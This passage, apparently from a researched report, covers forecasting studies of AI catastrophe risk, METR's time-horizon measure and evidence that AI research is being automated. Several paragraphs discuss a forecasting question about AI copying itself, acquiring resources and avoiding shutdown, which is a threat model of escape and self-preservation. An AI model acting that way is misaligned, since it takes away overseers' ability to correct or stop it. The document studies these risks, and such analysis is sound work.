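Under this formula, a question's VOD can never be above zero if two people give it the same chance of a yes, however much they would learn from the answer. A question can narrow their disagreement in expectation only if they already predict its answer differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme example in which one person puts the risk at 60% and the other at 1%. Both would say 60% if artificial general intelligence arrived, but one is 99% sure that it will and the other is 99% sure that it won't. Asking whether it will arrive would remove about 40% of their disagreement.

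In the 2022 tournament, the two sides often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, which helps explain why good shared tests are so hard to find. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* later showed much the same pattern.

### The questions that scored best

The table gives median scores for some of the questions. VOI is a percentage of each person's maximum, and the last column shows the share of the disagreement between a paired skeptic and concerned forecaster that the answer should remove.

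| Question (to resolve by 2030) | Chance of yes: skeptics / concerned | VOI: skeptics / concerned | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 0.90% / 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.00% / 2.04% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1.15% / 0.43% | 0.57% |
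| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.45% / 0.00% | 0.00% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.09% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% / 10% | 0.00% / 0.29% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.00% / 2.43% | −10.33% |

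These are low scores. Each participant's favourite questions scored higher, typically 5% of the maximum for concerned participants and nearly 10% for skeptics, but the favourites differed from person to person.

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than meaning that they would just follow their peers. But the two groups trusted different people. If leading alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

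Beyond that, the concerned group cared most about alignment research and war between major powers, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. The question about near-term economic growth was worth nothing to the median member of either group, partly because 4% growth has happened before. But the concerned group valued the question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 at about 9% of their maximum, more than any question about 2030. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference, so the answer would probably widen the gap.

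### An AI that can copy itself

The best question for narrowing the gap asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation, and the evaluator would decide what counted as effective.

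This question would remove more disagreement than any other resolving by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs. In the pair with the median score, the skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would widen to about 30.3 points if the question resolved yes and narrow to about 19.2 if it resolved no. Given a combined 22% chance of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by 5.35%, to about 21.5 points. They apply the logarithmic score to the gap in points; averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. By either method, the best question in the study should narrow this pair's gap by about one point.

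This result is discouraging for anyone who wants a warning sign, because most of the expected agreement comes from a no, which would reassure the concerned group but can't be certain until the end of 2030. A yes would raise the skeptics' median forecast tenfold, to 1%, but they saw only a 1% chance of a yes. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some in that group would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would be reassured that an evaluation had caught the problem in time.

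One skeptic also objected that a model might have the three abilities in a very weak form, and could have them without harming anyone. This seems a fair criticism of the wording. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may read the question and imagine a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine one that only technically qualifies. This could explain part of the apparent disagreement about what a yes would mean.

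### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups misunderstood each other. In a closing survey, each side could state the other's main arguments in roughly the other's own terms.

Part of the explanation is that a skeptic's expected movement has to be small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. A few years of evidence may also reveal little about a risk that runs to 2100.

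Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (the median skeptic gave this a 90% probability, and the median concerned participant 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would keep needing people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. These are versions of the premise that adoption is gradual, which seems to have mattered much more to these skeptics than any belief that AI would stay weak.

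Most of the disagreement disappears when forecasts cover a thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable was 30% among skeptics and 40% among concerned participants. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If many skeptics think this way, a government could get people to agree on a response before they agree on the probability.

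The remaining explanation is that the two groups had different default views of the world. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that humans would go extinct only if a long chain of things went wrong. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought that survival would need a long chain of things to go right. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

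The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary said that this counts as a difference in worldview only if these people reason the same way about other subjects, and that it might otherwise be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. A further comment was that an argument's failure to move smart people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

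That last point would be more convincing if those records covered this kind of question. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill concerns geopolitical events within two years. They have done poorly on AI. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. The experts had underestimated progress too.

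### How much the numbers can bear

Each group had only eleven people, so chance could easily have changed the results. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants, the top few questions for the concerned group mostly kept their places, but much of the skeptics' ranking looked like noise. The organisers had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general.

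The conditional estimates are probably the weakest part, since there is little evidence that anyone can make them well. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if the answer was yes. When concerned participants spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also misjudge how much events will change their estimates. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially during the study because of political attention to AI.

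The study didn't measure how forecasters would update if several questions resolved as yes together. This is a serious omission for anyone designing triggers, because if AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, other warning signs will probably have appeared too. We can't infer the combined effect of five related questions from one that closes 5% of the gap between forecasters.

### The questions in late 2026

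The mathematics question appears to have been resolved more than three years early. The question was whether an AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to qualify, since the hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists. Skeptics had given a yes a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%.

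The participants expected the answer to hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a yes. Yet progress in mathematics was an important reason for Patel's change of mind about when superintelligence will arrive. These reactions are compatible, because someone can expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it more dangerous. But the participants' answers were ten-minute guesses from 2023, so it would be worth asking the same people again now.

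The question about self-copying AI runs until the end of 2030. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle it, since that assessment was about the speed of research. The second-best question for narrowing the gap is whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark will fall a hundredfold within a month, a far more abrupt change than the doubled pace that METR found. Both groups agreed that this would be a bad sign, mainly because they thought it could hardly happen unless AI had learned to improve itself.

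## What does the growing length of tasks AI can do show?

Narayanan asked advocates of government intervention for a continuous measure of AI progress that relates to the real world. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The doubling time, which is how long the longest measured time horizon takes to double, has since become a common shorthand for the speed of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart measures performance on a set of software tasks, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

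### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a task that takes a person three seconds, the AI agent has to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. In one that takes a person about an hour, it gets examples of data in two formats and has to write a program that converts one into the other. In one that takes a person eight hours, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

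METR first hired skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated them.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times (METR now uses six). A computer scored every attempt, and METR counted each one as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark that represented human performance.

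The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each agent. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, where the probability is 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β).

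Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a slope, β, of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 2.4-hour tasks, and 36% of 24-hour tasks. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

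### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to delegate a job can't tell from its length which of these groups it belongs to.

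The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task on this scale might therefore take an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer can do. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

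### The trend and its ceiling

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the longest horizon had doubled every 207 days since then, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In a January 2026 revision called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 4.3 months.

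| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These figures come from more than one version of the tasks and the analysis, so small differences between them mean little. The later figures are also much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were no tasks left that the model clearly couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated.

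On 8 May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and the interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing three people on one 100-hour task would take 300 paid hours, and the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper would cover only about 25 such attempts. METR can estimate the times instead, but then the figures for the longest tasks depend on researchers' guesses.

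METR published its replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which the full title describes as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

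### Why the ceiling matters for a trigger

Suppose that in February 2026 a government had promised to act once the 50% time horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, ten months of growth would give:

at a doubling time of 7 months: 12 × 2^(10/7) ≈ 32 hours

at a doubling time of 4.3 months: 12 × 2^(10/4.3) ≈ 60 hours

By December, the faster trend would have met the condition but the slower one would not. The task set of May 2026 could not have shown which trend was right, because both December figures are far above its ceiling of 16 hours. Both trends would have passed that ceiling by about May. The interval for Opus 4.6 in February already included both December figures.

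One remedy is to start the response when evaluators can no longer rule out a 40-hour horizon. But this rule would have triggered the response in February, when the best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours and the upper end of the interval was 66. Such an early trigger might be acceptable only for a cheap response, such as paying for longer tasks.

Uncertainty about the human times is another problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ. This is 1.2 doublings, so at the faster rate the 40-hour trigger could start about five months too early or too late. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%.

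The doubling time is more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope. A trigger based on the doubling time would therefore be less sensitive to how METR timed its contractors, but it would also be slower to respond, because it takes several new models to establish that a trend has changed. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

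A doubling in task length may also not always represent the same gain in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so claims that AI is accelerating or stalling depend on the scale used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how the difficulty of tasks for AI varies with the time they take people, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

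This weakens any argument that relies on a burst of growth in the easy stretch. It doesn't account for the growth since early 2025, because o3 was already at 110 minutes, and Fithian found that difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time for tasks above 30 minutes.

METR's schedule would also be a practical obstacle. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. Its results page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as having no estimate. The page covers only public models, so a system in use inside a company wouldn't appear on it. METR says its reporting isn't a complete record, and a government couldn't base a legal condition on measurements that nobody is obliged to make.

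### How forecasters used the trend

Several forecasters had treated the horizon as a leading indicator of when AI would automate software engineering, and they changed their forecasts as it moved, though not always towards greater alarm. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. The horizon instead doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than it had been, with no very large jumps.

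Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. About five weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6's horizon was already half her year-end forecast. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

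This revision looks large if judged only by the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, because the interval around it stretched down almost to the previous model's five hours. But Cotra said she didn't take the 12 hours literally, and she also gave weight to the individual results. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although these projects had unusually precise specifications.

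Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for much longer. It is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, but teams routinely divide a project that would take one person a year. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully. But if it worked even fairly well, the measured horizon could rise sharply without much change in the underlying ability. That rise would come at about the task length where a government might want to set a threshold.

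The AI Futures Project relied on the horizon more heavily. Its model forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Both had shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, partly because of METR's January revision. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

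This forecast depends heavily on assumptions outside the data. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 2.4 hours, it would have to double almost ten times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take until roughly the spring of 2029, so a median of mid-2028 seems to require the trend to speed up. In August, Lifland and colleagues named this as one of the method's main weaknesses, because people strongly disagree about how much the trend should speed up, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. They also didn't know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

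The revisions by Cotra and the AI Futures Project shouldn't count as two independent warnings, because both responded to the same model's results on the same tasks. Progress had also been slower than in the AI Futures Project's scenario by most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group's much bigger revision in November came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, not from the length of tasks.

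### Clean tasks and messy work

The most serious objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unlike much real work. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and is scored automatically. Real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and unwritten goals. Companies can also train models directly on problems that a computer can check, so ability on such problems may grow faster than general ability.

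METR's own evidence supports part of this objection. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of an automatic scorer. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its collection of less formal research, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

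METR replies that agents scored lower on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If messiness divides the horizon by a constant factor, it delays when AI reaches a given level but doesn't prevent AI from reaching it. Even a tenfold overestimate of the horizon would mean a delay of only 3.3 doublings, which is 14 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

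This is good evidence that the chart measures something real. It is weaker evidence about work that can't be scored automatically, because even the messiest tasks in the comparison were scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues accepted that the trend might be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the company's use of coding agents in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A single time horizon would not show how widely success rates varied within one company's research.

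In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same report to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate METR horizons at an 80% success rate. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matched models and 41 times Google's. One comparison implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was only about 12 minutes. Naam also found that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

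The 80% figures probably exaggerate the difference. If a tenth of the real tasks were impossible, perhaps because they lacked necessary information, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short however capable it was. Critics have raised this possibility with Naam. The gap looks smaller at 50%. Success on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon somewhere near that length, which is still several times shorter than the "at least 16 hours" that METR gave Mythos Preview in the spring. Naam's data also come mostly from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's models might do better.

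The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or less than two years at the faster rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, METR's reply fails, and the horizon is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do ordinary research work. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether the gap will keep widening, but repeating OpenAI's measurement every quarter, at several companies and with the same kinds of task, probably could.

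In its November update, METR began testing judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, whose group works on open-world evaluations, welcomed the change in approach and said the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Because the first task produced no useful evaluations, it can't show how quickly models are improving at it. The first AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff want to use would be a more informative sign than another doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can do.

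### Which premise the trend tests

The length of tasks AI can do is doubling faster, which is evidence against the premise that AI progress is slow. Anyone who expected software agents to plateau in 2025 was wrong, and errors in measuring how long the tasks take people can't easily explain why the doubling time fell from seven months to four. The evidence is strongest for work with clear goals and automatic checks. It counts much less against a skeptic who expected slow progress in research judgment or in managing people.

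During 2026, METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. They could not have shown whether progress had stalled at 20 hours that summer or jumped to 60, so a skeptic can't cite the lack of reliable readings above 16 hours as evidence of a plateau.

The trend has little bearing on whether adoption is gradual, because we can't infer from an agent's success in a test environment whether a hospital or a bank will let it act.

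The horizon also doesn't show whether institutions will adapt in time, although a shorter doubling time gives them less time to do so. It can't test whether dangers will first appear in small forms, because it measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, not whether the agent does anything harmful along the way.

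## What would reveal that AI research is being automated?

METR's published time horizons cover only models that the public can use, but AI companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, which also led to the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosive acceleration in AI research was. Most agreed that it was possible, and that it could happen secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world.

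The premise that progress will be slow and visible could fail before outsiders notice. AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit from AI because their staff know what the models do well and tailor new ones to their own research tasks. One AI company employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. If a company's best model gives its researchers an advantage over competitors, the company may keep that model private for longer.

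Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at their old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic hadn't released.

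### Four models of automation

Workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four.

In the explosion model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. It then takes on more complex tasks, and the gain grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes each bottleneck, and people's involvement and understanding fall towards zero. The fizzle model begins the same way, but the improvements are too small to sustain further ones. AI does more and more of the research, but capabilities plateau fairly early.

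The Amdahl's law model takes its name from a rule in computing: if you speed up some parts of a system, the other parts increasingly hold it back. AI might write code and run experiments, for instance, while people still have to devise research programmes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster:

20 + 80/10 = 28 hours

100/28 ≈ 3.6 times faster

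The 20 hours that AI couldn't speed up now make up 71% of the project. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times faster than without AI.

In the expanding pie model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

A measured doubling of research speed is compatible with any of these models. In the example above, AI would double the speed by doing about 56 of the 100 hours of work ten times faster. That could be an early stage of an explosion or most of the gain that AI will ever provide.

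Participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would matter in other fields. Some thought it obvious that an AI good at AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected each new field to require expensive data collection and slow trial and error in the real world. Such a delay would give society time to respond, but anyone watching only the wider economy would meanwhile see little sign of the automation.

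### Indicators and the ladder of research tasks

Toner and colleagues group the possible indicators into three families:

- **Broad capabilities** that high levels of automation would probably require. These include completing long tasks, handling messy ones, and learning new facts and skills on the job. They may be leading indicators, but apart from METR's time horizon there are few ways to measure them.
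- **Benchmarks of AI research tasks.** These may also be leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. They are repeatable, but they don't reflect real working conditions.
- **Signs inside AI companies**, such as how they divide spending between staff and computing, whom they hire, how large a task they delegate to AI, and how far their private models are ahead of their public ones. These reflect real use, but they are trailing indicators and may reveal trade secrets.

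Hiring could be an especially slow sign, because a company might sideline its human researchers well before it changed whom it hired or fired. But whether a sign is early or late depends on the outcome being predicted. A rise in work delegated to AI comes after automation has begun, though it could come before a dangerous system affects anyone outside the company. A government that saw the figures promptly could treat the rise as an early warning.

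The report also arranges AI research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. A realistic test of research strategy would need code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep such material private, and the public versions may already be in models' training data.

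Full automation requires AI to do the work on the top rungs, which it will probably be able to do last. Data from those rungs may therefore show little until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, the report suggests tracking how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next. This seems worth doing, though four rungs give only three intervals, and the last step may be much harder or easier than the earlier ones.

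Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has evidence about the first three rungs. In engineering, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. For experiments, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to get a fourfold speed-up.

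The evidence on whether AI can generate research ideas is more mixed. Claude agents designed all the experiments in a project on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap that two human researchers had narrowed by about 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

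In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative. But METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed in its November tests, so the evidence that AI has reached the first two rungs seems much stronger than the evidence that it has reached the third.

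### How much faster research has become

Randomised trials are the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers and found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. In February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* said that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but that the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. The study therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helped most.

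AI's growing usefulness made the trial harder to run, partly because many developers had begun to run several agents at once. Suppose someone finishes four tasks together in four hours, when each would have taken two hours on its own. Every task appears to take twice as long, although the person's output has doubled.

Companies' own figures are easier to get but harder to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people have trouble estimating such effects accurately.

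Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably isn't keeping up with its measures of activity. The Rundown AI reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful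 tasks lasting four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

In early 2026, research speed-up was one of the areas where *AI 2027* seemed furthest ahead of reality. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they scored the speed-up of AI software research at only 17% of the predicted pace, against about 65% for their quantitative predictions overall. They later explained that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They thought growth since then had been close to what they expected. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both the starting point and the later estimate were educated guesses.

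METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

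The estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The lower figure may arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make recent growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

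Even with these reservations, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who helped write the CSET report, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Anthropic's public statements were also slightly more reassuring than its private ones. In its public August report, the company described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning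 threshold.

### How both sides can explain the evidence away

The CSET report's central finding is that new data may not settle the dispute between people who expect rapid progress towards superintelligence and people who expect a plateau below human ability in some important areas. Both groups hold assumptions that let them explain why contrary evidence is temporary.

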